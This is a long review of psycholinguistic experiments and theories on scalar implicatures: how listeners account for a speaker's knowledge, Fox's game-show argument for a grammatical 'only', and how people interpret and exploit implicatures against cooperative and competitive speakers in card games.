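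### A fork that the speaker did not see

Breheny, Ferguson and Katsos (2013), in *Taking the Epistemic Step*, tested an implicature that doesn't depend on "some". Two people, one of them working with the researchers, watched short videos on separate monitors and described them to each other. In one video, a woman sits behind two opaque boxes, with some spoons and forks between the boxes. She puts a spoon into box A, then a spoon into box B, and then a fork into box A. The speaker begins with "The woman put a spoon into box B" and then goes on to box A.

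A listener who has seen the whole video can guess the box before the speaker names it. If the speaker had meant box A, she would have mentioned the fork too, so "a spoon into" already suggests box B. The inference to "a spoon and nothing else" is an ad hoc implicature, so the listener has to work out from the video what else the speaker could have said.

In some trials, a screen prevented the speaker from seeing the last event, and the listener knew this. As far as the speaker could tell, each box contained one spoon, so "a spoon into" could be followed by either box. Breheny and colleagues tracked the listeners' eyes while she spoke. Listeners favoured box B before she named it if she had seen everything, but not if she had missed the fork.

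This is stronger evidence for an early check than reading times are, because the listeners had seen the fork themselves. If they had relied on their own knowledge and corrected themselves afterwards, they should have looked at box B first in both cases. But the screen came down in only some trials, which made it a conspicuous reminder of what the speaker had missed. A few listeners could also have ignored the screen, and the group average might not show it.

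### How brains respond to a partly informed player

In *The Cost of the Epistemic Step*, Spychalska, Reimer and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of the check in the brain's electrical activity. Participants saw four face-up cards on a table and two face-down cards beside it, and heard a recorded player called Lena describe them. All four face-up cards might show apples, while two or three also showed hedgehogs. Lena could say "Some cards on the table contain apples", which concerns only cards she can see, or "Some cards in the game contain apples", which also covers the two she can't. The picture was the same in both cases, so only her choice of phrase determined whether she knew enough to say "all".

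Participants judged whether each description was appropriate. Of the 44 whose answers the researchers analyzed, 33 accepted both sentences about apples, apparently taking "some" to mean "at least some". Ten usually rejected the sentence about the table but accepted the one about the game, as they would if they inferred "not all" only when the speaker was informed. The remaining participant rejected both.

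The ten who distinguished between the sentences took an average of 638 milliseconds to accept "some cards in the game contain apples", but 559 if the sentence ended with "hedgehogs". The 33 others took almost the same time for both (574 and 578). Usable brain recordings from nine of the ten showed a more negative voltage towards the back of the head after "apples" than after "hedgehogs", from about 650 to 800 milliseconds after the word began (p = .025). Spychalska and colleagues attribute this difference to the effort of going back to the scene and checking what Lena could know.

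They ran a second experiment to get more people who responded this way, and found 15. The difference in response time reappeared (658 milliseconds against 574), but the difference in voltage was no longer quite significant (p = .069). A comparison of "apples" between the two phrases did show a late negative response when Lena was talking about the whole game (p = .007), which had been borderline in the first experiment (p = .056).

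The extra time suggests that these participants did more than take "some" literally when Lena was poorly informed. But the brain response came late. The same group's brains responded after about 250 milliseconds when the sentence ended with a word for something that was not in the picture, such as "bridges". The timing of such effects is only approximate, but a gap of some 400 milliseconds looks more like a follow-up check than a filter that works from the start. The participants also had good reason to check, because the researchers had told them that Lena couldn't see the face-down cards and that a description was appropriate only if it was known to be true. So the experiment can't show whether people would do the same unprompted.

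### When the listener can see more than the speaker

Lena's listeners knew no more about the cards than she did. But listeners often know something that the speaker doesn't, and they have to ignore it when interpreting what the speaker says. In an experiment by Keysar and colleagues in 2000, a speaker asked for "the small candle" while the listener could see an even smaller one that the speaker couldn't see. Listeners often looked at the hidden candle. Later researchers objected that the hidden candle was also the best match for the words, and found that when two objects matched equally well, listeners preferred the one that both people could see.

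In *Perspective-taking in deriving implicatures*, Katsos, Gonzales de Linares and colleagues (2023) adapted this task to ad hoc implicature. Participants saw four cards, one of them shaded to show that the speaker couldn't see it, and followed instructions such as "Pick the card with pears". In one version 59 participants read the instructions, and in the other 49 heard them. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

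| Cards that match "pears" | Correct card | Written | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visible card with pears and bananas | That card | 98 | 98 |
| Two visible cards, only one of them with nothing but pears | Pears only | 96 | 93 |
| Two identical cards, one hidden from the speaker | The visible one | 90 | 93 |
| Visible card with pears and bananas, hidden card with pears only | Pears and bananas | 78 | 75 |
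| The same two cards, plus a visible card with pears only | The visible card with pears only | 93 | 92 |

In the fourth row, the critical condition, the speaker can see only one card with pears, so she must mean the one with pears and bananas. A listener who forgets what she can see will infer "pears and nothing else" and choose the card hidden from her. This card accounted for 63 of the 67 errors in the written version and 92 of the 100 in the spoken version.

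Participants probably didn't just dislike choosing a card with bananas when the speaker had mentioned only pears, because the first row required the same choice and almost everyone made it. They also hadn't lost track of the hidden card. In the spoken version, the researchers occasionally asked for the card that the speaker couldn't see, and participants made 3 errors in 392 trials. The researchers had also told participants that the speaker couldn't ask for that card.

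Katsos and colleagues tentatively explain the much better results in the last row. A listener who forgets the speaker's view there finds two cards with only pears, and the tie may prompt him to think again. In the fourth row, he finds a single satisfactory card and has no reason to look further. They also mention guessing, which could explain most of the difference. If listeners forget the speaker's view equally often in both rows and guess whenever there is a tie, they should choose wrongly in about 11 percent of the trials in the last row. They actually did so in 7 or 8 percent, so thinking again may explain only a small part of the difference.

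Most choices were correct even in the fourth row, so listeners usually allowed for what the speaker couldn't see. But they failed to do so in more than a fifth of cases, even though the task was simple and every trial included a visible reminder, so this check is hardly automatic. The experiment shows that listeners sometimes draw an implicature that the speaker could not have intended, and then act on it. It doesn't show when they make the check, since response times didn't differ reliably between the five arrangements.

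### When the speaker's information is out of date

The speaker in the card task lacks a piece of information, whereas Barr, Sirniö and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension*, studied what happens when the speaker has the wrong information. They tested size adjectives rather than "some" or ad hoc implicatures. Suppose you can see a large bone, a small bone and a single large envelope, and someone starts to say, "Click on the large". You will probably look at the large bone before you hear the noun, because a speaker who wanted the only envelope would not need to mention its size. If there is also a small envelope, you have to wait for the noun.

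In the experiments, the speaker looked at the screen, planned her description and turned away. Then one object changed while the listener watched. A raincloud might become a small envelope, so the speaker had seen one pair of objects differing in size but the listener now saw two. The reverse change left the listener with one pair after the speaker had seen two. Each experiment had 32 listeners, and the table gives their average response times in milliseconds.

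| Pairs the speaker saw | Pairs the listener saw | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 1074 | 963 |
| One | Two | 1234 | 1075 |
| Two | One | 1222 | 1088 |
| Two | Two | 1109 | 1034 |

Listeners were fastest when they and the speaker had both seen one pair. In Experiment 2, this was also the only condition in which their gaze moved towards the correct object during the adjective. When the two had seen different numbers of pairs, listeners were even slower than when both had seen two pairs and nobody could have settled on an object early. In Experiment 1, listeners also had more to remember when the numbers differed, because the speaker had seen the same screen as they had only in the matching conditions. Experiment 2 removed this difference by changing an object behind the speaker's back on every trial, and the pattern remained.

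Barr and colleagues found none of three expected patterns. Listeners who adopted the speaker's view should have settled early whenever she had seen one pair, while listeners who used only their own view should have done so whenever they themselves saw one pair. A mixture of the two views should have produced intermediate speeds.

Their results also suggest another interpretation of the fork experiment. In that experiment, listeners waited when their own view allowed an early guess but the speaker's did not. They may have reasoned from the speaker's view, or they may have waited because the two views differed. Separating these explanations requires the opposite case, in which only the speaker's view allows an early guess. Barr's listeners waited in that case too. An earlier study by Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus found that listeners settled early when an object was hidden from the speaker,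 but it had only about a sixth as many observations. People may also find it easier to ignore something the speaker hasn't seen than to reason from her outdated belief.

Barr and colleagues offer two explanations for the disruption. Listeners who notice a relevant conflict may become cautious and suspend the inference until they have heard more. Or they may be unable to work out the implications of two incompatible views at once, and lose time switching between them. Barr and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. The response times seem to favour the second slightly. A listener who only suspended the inference would wait for the noun, just as listeners did when both people had seen two pairs, yet the mismatches added another 41 to 54 milliseconds in Experiment 2. Caution could explain this only if noticing the conflict, or being careful, itself took time.

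On either explanation, listeners keep track of what the speaker has seen. In Experiment 2, they chose correctly 98 percent of the time even when the change had made her description wrong for the objects on the screen. But they did not use this knowledge quickly to interpret her words. In the critical trials, the noun soon showed which object she meant, and almost every final choice was correct. A listener who hears "some of the letters have checks inside" gets no such help from the rest of the sentence.

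## A game-show host who withholds what he knows, and the grammatical theory of "not all"

Laura and Lena would have told their listeners more if they had known more. Grice also described a speaker who knows the answer and openly withholds part of it. In his example, the organiser of a treasure hunt tells the players that the prize is either in the garden or in the attic. Normally, a listener would conclude that the speaker doesn't know which. But the players know he hid the prize himself, and they don't find the hint odd.

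"Or" usually supports a second inference, that only one of the two options is true. Grice's example can't show whether this inference survives, because a single prize can't be in two places anyway. Fox (2014), in *Cancelling the Maxim of Quantity*, therefore uses a different game. A television show has 100 boxes, five of which contain a million dollars each. The host knows which five. Contestants can choose a box at any time and leave with its contents. Occasionally the host gives a hint that everyone knows is incomplete, such as "There is money in box 20 or 25."

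Fox observed that contestants won't think the host is ignorant, but can still conclude that the two boxes don't both contain money. From this he argued that grammar supplies "not both", because it can't come from reasoning about why the host didn't say more. If he is right, grammar should supply "not all" too.

### The argument against the standard recipe

The argument runs as follows:

1. On the standard recipe, listeners infer "not both" because they assume that a speaker who believed "both" would have said so.
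2. Contestants can't assume this about the host. If he knew that both boxes contained money, he would keep quiet about it, because saying so would spoil the game.
3. So, on the standard recipe, contestants should not be able to infer "not both" from the hint.
4. But they can infer it, so it must have another source.

Fox supports the second premise by noting that contestants don't infer from "or" that the host doesn't know which box to name. They would draw this ignorance inference if they expected him to tell them everything he knew. But the reason they don't might only be that they have been told he knows. Fox therefore considers a host who starts out ignorant and receives bits of information during the show, so that contestants can't tell how much he knows. They still don't infer that he is ignorant, which suggests that they have stopped expecting a full answer.

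For the fourth premise, Fox compares the hint with "There is money in box 20 or 25 or both", which never suggests "not both". When contestants don't expect a full answer, the standard recipe gives them no reason to treat the two hints differently. But if both boxes turned out to hold a million dollars, a contestant who heard the plain hint could reasonably complain that the host was wrong, because he had said 20 *or* 25. The complaint would make no sense if he had added "or both". Fox finds the same contrast between "some of the red boxes" and "some or all of the red boxes".

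Listeners can still expect a full answer from a speaker whose interests conflict with theirs. In another of Fox's examples, a prosecutor asks whether a defendant has any Swiss bank accounts in his name, and he replies, "Either under my name or under my secretary's." The prosecutor can ask whether he seriously expects the court to believe that he doesn't know which. The defendant may want to hold back, but he has a duty to answer fully, so his reply still implies that he doesn't know. Paul, who will have to pay for Maria's windows, is more like the defendant than the host, because he is pretending to give her a full answer.

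### An unspoken "only"

On the grammatical theory, a sentence can contain an unpronounced operator, written exh, which works much like "only". Adding it is called exhaustification. The operator takes a sentence together with its alternatives and denies the stronger ones. For "some", the result is simple:

exh(some of the windows leaked) = some of the windows leaked, and not all of them did

"Or" needs more care. The stronger alternatives to "20 or 25" are "20", "25" and "20 and 25", and denying all three would contradict the sentence. Denying only "20" would be consistent but arbitrary. Fox solved this problem in his 2007 chapter *Free Choice and the Theory of Scalar Implicatures*. His rule is to find every largest set of alternatives that one can deny without contradicting the sentence, and then to deny only the alternatives that belong to all of these sets. Here the sets are {20, 20 and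 25} and {25, 20 and 25}. Only "20 and 25" belongs to both, so:

exh(20 or 25) = (20 ∨ 25) ∧ ¬(20 ∧ 25)

Chierchia, Fox and Spector explain "20 or 25 or both" by applying an operator to "20 or 25" alone. The whole sentence then means "exactly one of the two boxes, or both". A further operator can't rule out "both", for the same reason that it can't rule out box 20 in the plain hint.

None of these definitions mentions the speaker. If Maria interprets Paul's sentence as containing the operator, "not all" is part of what he has said. She only needs to assume that he believes what he says to conclude B(some ∧ ¬all). She doesn't have to draw the weak inference first or assume separately that he is competent.

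The grammatical theory adds a piece of grammar, but Fox argues that it also makes the maxim of quantity simpler. Suppose the maxim requires speakers to share all the relevant information they have. If Paul knew that some windows had stayed dry, he should have said that too. Since he said neither "all" nor "not all", Maria should conclude that he doesn't know which is true. So this maxim produces only ignorance inferences. To let listeners infer "not all", users of the standard recipe have them compare "some" with "all" but not with "some but not all", and must justify that restriction. Fox thinks that the two theories are about equally complicated, and that only evidence can decide between them.

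### How listeners choose between two readings

If the operator were compulsory, Laura's listeners should have inferred "not all" no matter how many letters she had opened. Fox treats it as optional, so "some of the letters have checks" has two parses, or grammatical analyses, one with the operator and one without. Listeners have to choose between them, and their doubts about the speaker can affect this choice.

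When Laura has left a letter unopened, the parse with the operator would have her claim that at least one letter has no check, and she may have no evidence for that. When she has opened every letter, the parse without the operator would imply, under the simple maxim, that she doesn't know whether all the letters have checks, although she has just looked. Listeners who know how much she has seen should therefore prefer the parse with the operator when she has opened every letter, but not when she has left one unopened. This matches the bets in the letters experiment.

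Contestants in the game show don't expect a full answer, so they have one less reason to prefer the operator. Fox therefore predicts that they can infer "not both", but not that they usually will. This makes his theory hard to refute, since almost any rate of inference above zero would fit. The standard recipe is easier to refute because it predicts that the inference will disappear.

The ambiguity also affects how we judge a misleading speaker. If all of Maria's windows leaked, Paul's claim that some leaked is true without the operator and false with it. Maria can fairly object that he told her something false, but it would also be fair for Paul to reply that he meant the reading without the operator.

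### Money and slime

Fox relied on his own judgments about the game. Agyemang (2020) tested them in a master's thesis, *Scalar implicatures under uncertainty*. Participants imagined that the previous contestant had heard the hint, chosen box 20 and found a million dollars. They then chose either box 25 or some other box. After the plain hint, 22 percent chose box 25, compared with 39 percent after the hint with "or both".

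A participant who took "or" literally would have no reason to avoid box 25. The money in box 20 has already made the hint true, and the other 99 boxes still contain four prizes. But people may avoid it because they know that game shows try to limit how much money they give away. Marty, Romoli and colleagues (2022), in *Implicating in semi-cooperative contexts*, tested this explanation by adding a second game, in which five of the 100 boxes meant that a celebrity would have a tank of slime poured over them. Shows of this kind have no reason to limit how often that happens. If the previous celebrity chose box 20 and got slimed, participants who had inferred "not both" should choose box 25, because it must be safe.

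The 202 participants each played one game and heard one type of hint. The table gives the percentage whose choice fitted "not both".

| Game | After "20 or 25" | After "20 or 25, or both" |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 74 | 36 |
| Slime | 74 | 24 |

The difference between the hints was significant in both games, and Marty and colleagues found no sign that the type of game mattered. The comparison slightly overstates the case for Fox, because "or both" may have made people think that both boxes were especially likely to contain something. In the money game, 64 percent chose box 25 after hearing "or both", although the words gave no logical reason to prefer that box. But after the plain hint in the slime game, about three quarters chose a box the host had warned them about, which is hard to explain unless they thought it was safe.

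In a second experiment with 203 new participants, the host said only that previous contestants were *unaware* that there was money, or slime, in box 20 or 25. The host thus took the fact about the boxes for granted instead of asserting it. Participants still made the "not both" choice much more often after "or" than after "or both" (73 versus 30 percent with money, and 61 versus 20 percent with slime).

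These results make Fox's fourth premise credible. They don't independently confirm that the ignorance inference was missing, because participants learned from the instructions that the host knew where everything was.

### Replies based on the host's aims

*Disjunction and ignorance*, a Hong Kong Polytechnic University course page, gives a simple Gricean reply. A host would never say "There's a prize behind Door #1", so listeners don't treat that sentence as an alternative, and they don't conclude that he avoided it out of ignorance. But he would never say that there were prizes behind both doors either, so the same reasoning should also stop listeners from inferring "not both".

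Philippe Schlenker and Sasha Podobryaev suggested a more elaborate reply, which Fox discusses. Contestants pretend that the hint comes from an imaginary speaker who shares everything he knows. This speaker would not know which box has the money, but would believe that the boxes don't both have it. Contestants then attribute his beliefs to the real host, but not his ignorance, because the host may know more. Fox asks why contestants should assume that the host shares all of these beliefs. If they imagine someone as similar to the host as possible, they should also attribute the ignorance to the host whenever he might be ignorant, but they don't. Fox also asks what entitles contestants to assume that the imaginary speaker knows whether both boxes have money.

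Fox's other objection uses a longer hint, in which the host says he has been able to ascertain that there is money in box 20 or 25. Fox and his three informants thought that a contestant could accuse the host of not being completely honest if he turned out to have ascertained which box it was. The same accusation seemed inappropriate after the plain hint. So the longer hint, unlike the plain one, seems to let contestants conclude that the host doesn't know which box it is, as one would expect if an operator can apply to "able to ascertain". But this is weak evidence, because the informants found the accusation less natural than the complaint about "or", and a reviewer who tried "must" didn't find the effect.

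Marty and colleagues offer a Gricean reply to their own results. They propose that listeners consider what a speaker is willing to say as well as what he believes. With W for "the host is willing to say that", they replace the competence assumption with:

[B(both) ∧ W(both)] ∨ [B(¬both) ∧ W(¬both)]

The game's rules exclude W(both), so the second half must be true, and the host believes that the boxes don't both have money. He can be willing to say so because it doesn't identify a winning box. The same reasoning doesn't work for a single box, because if he were willing to say that box 20 was empty, the hint would reveal that box 25 has money.

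The weakness is that the inference comes almost entirely from the new assumption. Contestants could combine it with the rules and conclude, before the host said anything, that boxes 20 and 25 don't both have money. Marty and colleagues answer that listeners make the assumption to strengthen what a speaker has said, as far as the context allows. This seems more like a general preference for strong interpretations than reasoning about the host. They point out that the grammatical theory arguably needs such a preference too.

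Matthijs Westera proposed in 2022 that speakers also follow rules about what they draw attention to. They should mention only possibilities they take seriously, and all the relevant ones among these. The hint mentions box 20 and box 25, but not the possibility that both have money. If the host follows the "all" rule, he must have ruled that possibility out. Westera assumed that the game suspends the "only" rule, because the host may mention box 20 even when he knows it is empty.

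Zumchak and Schwarz (2026), in *Gricean views of exhaustification*, found a gap in this account. Westera defined the "all" rule in terms of the "only" rule, so that speakers must mention every relevant possibility that the "only" rule permits. If the game suspends the "only" rule completely, the rule permits everything, and the host's failure to mention "both" is no longer evidence of what he believes. One repair they offer is to write "that the speaker considers possible" into the "all" rule. The other is to weaken the "only" rule instead of suspending it, so that the speaker must think at least one of the mentioned possibilities might be true.

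Both repairs work, but Zumchak and Schwarz show that they require giving up part of Grice's original account, on which a speaker says too little because saying more would violate the maxim of quality. That account has the advantage of easily allowing for speakers who say too little out of tact or secrecy.

Probabilistic models can use the host's aims in another way. The basic RSA model has difficulty here because "or" and "or both" have the same literal meaning. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2015), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, extended it to listeners who are unsure what the speaker's words mean and infer their meanings while reasoning about his choices. Suppose that "or" is equally likely to mean "one or both" or "exactly one", and that "or both" always allows both. The host will use only these two hints but otherwise tries to be truthful and informative.

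If both boxes have money, the plain hint is true on only one of its two meanings, so the host is more likely to say "or both". If contestants start with even odds between one full box and two, and α is 1, the equations give a 0.30 chance of two full boxes after "or" and a 0.64 chance after "or both". They reproduce the contrast without assuming that the host tells everything he knows, but they do assume that "or" can mean "exactly one", which is close to the ambiguity in the grammatical theory. The source of the stronger meaning is still in dispute.

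### Ignorance inferences in the grammar

Fox's argument depends on grammar producing "not both" and the maxim of quantity producing ignorance inferences. Buccola and Haida (2018), in *Obligatory irrelevance and the computation of ignorance inferences*, point out that such a maxim could make ignorance inferences very common, since they can arise for any relevant matter the sentence leaves open.

Meyer (2013), in *Ignorance and Grammar*, derives both kinds of inference from grammar. On this theory, an asserted sentence contains a second silent operator, K, meaning roughly "the speaker believes that". The results depend on whether exh applies inside or outside K:

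K(exh(some)) = B(some ∧ ¬all)

exh(K(some)) = B(some) ∧ ¬B(all)

The first line gives the strong inference and the second gives the weak one. When exh applies outside K to "20 or 25", it also negates both "the speaker believes 20" and "the speaker believes 25". Since he believes that at least one of them is true, he doesn't know which.

This theory can explain the game show if contestants apply exh inside K but not outside it. They might do this because they care about the boxes and not the host's state of mind. Meyer also uses the theory to explain why "Some elephants are mammals" sounds odd. Grammar produces an implicature that conflicts with common knowledge, and listeners notice the conflict instead of dropping the implicature.

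### Three readings of "some"

The difference between the weak and strong inferences suggests a further test. "Some of the students are home" has three possible readings, which are true in different circumstances.

| The speaker believes | Literal reading | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are home | True | False | False |
| Some are home, perhaps all | True | True | False |
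| Some are home, but not all | True | True | True |

Asking only whether all the students are home would not separate the literal reading from the weak one, because both leave the question open. Dieuleveut, Chemla and Spector (2019), in *Distinctions between primary and secondary scalar implicatures*, used a task that could distinguish the literal, weak and strong readings. They found evidence of all three for "some" and "almost", but only of the literal and strong readings for number words and plurals, and suggest that these expressions work differently. This raises some doubt about Goodman and Stuhlmüller's second experiment, which treated "one" like "some".

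Dieuleveut and colleagues also found that people could get the strong reading of "some" when the experiment did not present the speaker as well informed. They take this as evidence against the classical Gricean account, in which the strong inference requires a well-informed speaker. They think it fits both the grammatical theory and some game-theoretic models in which speakers and listeners reason about each other's reasoning.

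One defence of the classical account is that listeners may assume speakers know what they are talking about unless there is a reason to think otherwise. A speaker would then not need to be described as well informed for listeners to draw the inference. *Competence by Default* (Bale, Noguchi and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 60 people. A speaker looked in all or only some sections of a box, then made a statement with "some". Half of the participants had to remember a pattern of dots while interpreting the statement. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the strong inference.

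| The speaker looked in | No memory task | Memory task |
|---|---|---|
| Every section | 65.6 | 56.7 |
| Some sections | 10.0 | 23.3 |

The memory task made people more likely to infer "not all" from a partly informed speaker, while the drop in such inferences for the fully informed speaker was not significant (p = .22). The difference between the two effects was significant (p < .001). Bale and colleagues conclude that listeners assume by default that a speaker is competent and need some effort to give up that assumption. So distracted listeners sometimes fail to allow for a speaker's partial knowledge, though more than three quarters of the answers about the partly informed speaker still avoided inferring "not all".

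The grammatical theory can also explain these results, because distracted people may fail to use what they know about the speaker when they choose between parses, and default to the one with the operator. The experiment is better evidence about how much effort it takes to allow for a speaker's ignorance than about the source of "not all".

The same problem affects experiments that vary whether there is a speaker at all. Porrini and colleagues point out that earlier studies contrasted two kinds of speaker, so participants had to think about the speaker to do the task. In their own card game, 95 people believed that a knowledgeable and helpful partner was describing the winning card, while 100 others just read the descriptions. Nobody needed to consider the partner's mind to play, but people drew more implicatures when they believed they had a partner. This suggests that the speaker matters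 even when the task doesn't call attention to her. It doesn't show whether people reason about the speaker to derive "not all" or to choose a parse that already contains it.

To separate the theories, researchers need cases where one of them rules out the inference. The simplest standard recipe rules it out for Fox's host, and the box choices count against that recipe. Fox also mentions Elinor Keenan's 1974 claim that speakers of Malagasy regularly withhold information their listeners would want. If she is right, the standard recipe predicts that Malagasy listeners should not draw scalar implicatures, while the grammatical theory allows them to.

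An opponent who gained from contestants' mistakes would be a more useful test of the newer Gricean replies than the host, because contestants can still trust the host to give fair hints. If they still took the opponent's "some" to mean "not all", her helpfulness could not explain it. However, they might also understand her to mean "not all" but refuse to believe it.

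## Card games against an opponent who describes the cards

In Dulcinati and Pouscoulous's *Quantity implicatures in a competitive game*, participants played an online card game with a virtual player. In each round, they saw two cards, read the virtual player's short description of the winning one, and tried to click on it. The virtual player was trying to help one group find the winning card and to make a second group click on the losing card. A third group also faced an opponent, but the rules did not allow her to lie.

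Each participant read 32 descriptions. Half were true of one card and false of the other, such as "On the winning card none of the objects are vases". The other half were true of both cards but had an implicature that fitted only one. For example, "On the winning card most of the objects are lamps" is true of a card that shows only lamps, but it suggests that the winning card also shows something else. Some of these descriptions used "some" or "most", and others relied on an ad hoc implicature.

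The game was meant to test Grice's account against the vigilance account. On Grice's account, participants should have no preference between the two cards when an opponent describes them, but on the vigilance account they may still prefer one.

The 140 participants chose the card that fitted the implicature less often against either opponent than with the helpful player (both p < .001). Against the opponent who could lie, their choices did not differ significantly from chance (p = .54 across participants and .09 across items). Against the opponent who could not lie, they chose that card more often than chance (p < .001). Dulcinati and Pouscoulous conclude that listeners infer implicatures from an opponent but are less likely to believe them.

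### What a choice of card can reveal

Suppose that a player draws the implicature in a proportion d of the rounds, and that when she does, she picks the card it fits with probability t. In the remaining rounds she guesses. The chance that she picks the card that fits the implicature is then:

dt + (1 − d)/2 = 1/2 + d(t − 1/2)

A player who has no idea whether to believe her opponent's hints chooses at chance level, however often she works out what they mean. Her choices look the same as those of a player who never draws an implicature, so the chance-level choices against an opponent who could lie are no evidence for Grice's prediction that listeners don't draw implicatures from uncooperative speakers. *Strategies of Deception* (Franke, Dulcinati and Pouscoulous, 2019) reports that participants in Dulcinati's 2018 doctoral thesis also treated an opponent's plain statements as false about half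 of the time. They presumably understood those statements but didn't know whether to believe them.

The result for the opponent who could not lie is more informative. Choices are above chance only if d is greater than zero and t is greater than 1/2, so at least some participants drew the implicature and believed it. This counts against the strict prediction that nobody would, but it doesn't show that people draw as many implicatures from an opponent as from a partner. A rate of 70 percent, for example, would result if players drew the implicature in every round and believed it 70 percent of the time, or if they drew it in 40 percent of the rounds and always believed it.

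Dulcinati and Pouscoulous suggest that participants to some extent regard a false implicature as a lie, and so expected the rule against lying to exclude it. If so, participants could trust the implicature without thinking that the opponent wanted to inform them. The grammatical theory offers a similar explanation. If "some of the objects are lamps" contains a silent "only", an opponent who says this about a card that shows nothing but lamps has said something false and broken the rule.

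Participants did not rely on the rule completely. They chose the card that fitted an implicature less often than they chose the right card when the description was plainly false of the other one (p < .001). They also followed implicatures from "some" and "most" more often than ad hoc ones (p = .004), a difference that did not appear with the helpful player. Dulcinati and Pouscoulous infer that people more readily count a false implicature as a lie when it comes from "some" than when it is ad hoc. That is plausible, but a difference in how easily people draw the two kinds would have been hard to detect with the helpful player if nearly everyone followed both.

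A shrewder player would have avoided the card that fitted the implicature. Suppose the winning card shows only lamps, and the losing card shows mostly lamps. An opponent who has to tell the truth can say that most of the objects are lamps, hoping that the listener will infer "not all" and click on the losing card. A listener who expected this would pick the card with only lamps. If most participants had reasoned this way, they would have chosen the card that fitted the implicature less often than chance. Instead, they tended to choose it.

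Pryslopska presented an earlier eye-tracking experiment on uncooperative speakers in 2013. Franke and colleagues report that her participants, too, chose the option that fitted the implicature less often when the speaker was uncooperative. They add that neither Pryslopska's participants nor Dulcinati's could learn the speaker's strategy, so the participants may have expected the speaker's implicatures to be sometimes true and sometimes false.

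### Asking what the speaker meant

The second study in Pouscoulous and Dulcinati's *Scalar implicatures in non-cooperative contexts* replaced the cards with short stories, which let the researchers ask directly what the speaker meant. Each of 425 people read one version of one of five stories. In one, you are about to take an exam at work and can't remember whether you have to answer all of the open questions to pass. You ask a colleague who has just taken it, and she says that some of them must be answered. In the cooperative version, everyone in the company gets a bonus if enough employees pass, while in the non-cooperative version only one person can pass.

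Participants then answered three yes-no questions. Given what the colleague said, was it possible that you had to answer all the open questions? Did she mean that you didn't need to answer them all? And was she trying to mislead you?

People who read about a competitor were more likely to think that "all" was possible (χ² = 36.42, p < .001) and that she was trying to mislead them (χ² = 67.61, p < .001). But the two groups did not differ significantly on what the speaker meant (χ² = 0.55, p = .46). If the groups were about the same size, the gap between them was at most about 30 percentage points on whether "all" was possible, 40 on whether the speaker was trying to mislead, and 4 on what she meant.

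The vigilance account predicts this pattern. It is better evidence than the card choices, because participants could report the speaker's meaning separately from their own belief. However, asking whether she meant "not all" suggests that meaning to anyone who hadn't thought of it. Participants could also have worked out from the competitor's motives what she would like them to believe, which Grice's account allows. The study was too small to rule out a difference of around ten points in what people took her to mean.

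### Choosing how to mislead

Franke and colleagues reversed the roles, so that participants described the cards. Each of the 103 participants saw a winning card with a green border and a losing card with a red one, and completed the sentence "The green card is the card where ..." with one of three endings. They believed that another person, who couldn't see the border colours, would use the description to look for the green card, but the guesser was a computer program. The 39 participants in the cooperative condition tried to help the guesser find the green card, while the other 64 tried to make the guesser choose the red one. They knew that the guesser was aware of their aim.

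In one round, for example, the endings were "some of the objects are pink", "some of the objects are keys" and "some of the objects are frogs". On the green card, all the objects were keys and some were pink; on the red card, all were pink and some were keys. The statement about keys was true of both cards, but its implicature fitted only the red one. Neither card had frogs, so mentioning them did not help the guesser. Other rounds used number words, ad hoc implicatures, or "all" and "none". In the "all" and "none" rounds, the ending that pointed to the red card was a lie.

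Before the main game, participants had 18 practice rounds in which they saw the guesser's choices. With 33 of the competitors, the guesser believed whatever they told him, so their best move was to describe the red card. With the other 31, he always chose the opposite card, as if he had seen through an attempted deception, so their best move was to describe the green card accurately and have him choose the red one.

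Many competitors didn't learn this. Only 19 of the 33 who had a trusting guesser, and 19 of the 31 who had a suspicious one, made the best choice in at least half of the practice rounds. The analysis concentrates on these 38 and on the participants in the cooperative condition, who all met the same threshold. The other competitors showed no clear pattern in the main game, but a reviewer pointed out that some may have chosen at random to hide their strategy, not because they were confused.

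In every condition, the successful learners most often chose the ending that would win. Against the trusting guesser, this meant lying when the endings used "all" or "none", and using false implicatures otherwise. The uninformative ending was never the most common choice. Participants exploited number words as reliably as "all" and "none", but usually did less well with "some" and ad hoc implicatures. Franke and colleagues take this as a sign that "three" literally means "exactly three", which would make misleading someone with a number closer to lying.

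After the game, participants judged how their partner would interpret sentences such as "Some trouts are fish". Those who mostly expected the partner to reject such sentences, presumably because all trout are fish, used false implicatures more reliably. With the trusting guesser, they showed no clear difference between "some" and any of the other expressions. But even participants who expected him to accept these sentences often used "some" to mislead him in the game. Judgments about isolated sentences may therefore underestimate how far people expect others to read "some" as "not all".

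The practice rounds had shown participants that the trusting guesser believed plain statements, but those rounds had included only "all" and "none". Participants extended this to "some" on their own. This supports the conclusion that speakers expect implicatures to work even on a listener who knows the speaker is an opponent.

The results with the suspicious guesser are harder to interpret, because a participant who ignored the instructions and honestly described the green card would have seemed to be playing a double bluff. Franke and colleagues reply that the successful learners who faced the trusting guesser had clearly understood the task, but those learners were not the participants who faced the suspicious guesser.

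The game also can't show whether deceivers prefer false implicatures to lies, because no round offered both. Two earlier games that used pictures instead of words come closer to answering this. As Franke and colleagues describe them, players in a 2011 study by Montague and colleagues preferred misleading hints to false ones when the receiver could check for falsehoods. In a 2017 study by Ransom and colleagues, which offered no false hints, players tended to give misleading hints to receivers they expected to be trusting and useless hints to those they expected to be suspicious.

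If both players reasoned the situation through, the speaker would have no reason to use a false implicature, because they would expect the listener to see through it. Franke and colleagues suggest that people reason only a few steps about each other. A listener who ignores the speaker's motives believes the implicature, a speaker who expects the listener to believe it exploits this, and a listener who expects to be misled picks the other card. Players who aren't sure how many steps the other person will take have reason to be unpredictable, which could also explain the chance-level choices in the listeners' game.

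### A helpful partner or no partner

People may act on fewer implicatures against an opponent than with a helpful player because the opponent makes them cautious, because the helpful player encourages them, or both. In a card game by Porrini and colleagues, people drew more implicatures when they believed they had a helpful partner, which gives some support to the second explanation. Participants read descriptions such as "On the winning card, some of the symbols are stars" and chose between a card showing only stars and a card that was face down. Those who chose the face-down card had probably inferred "not all".

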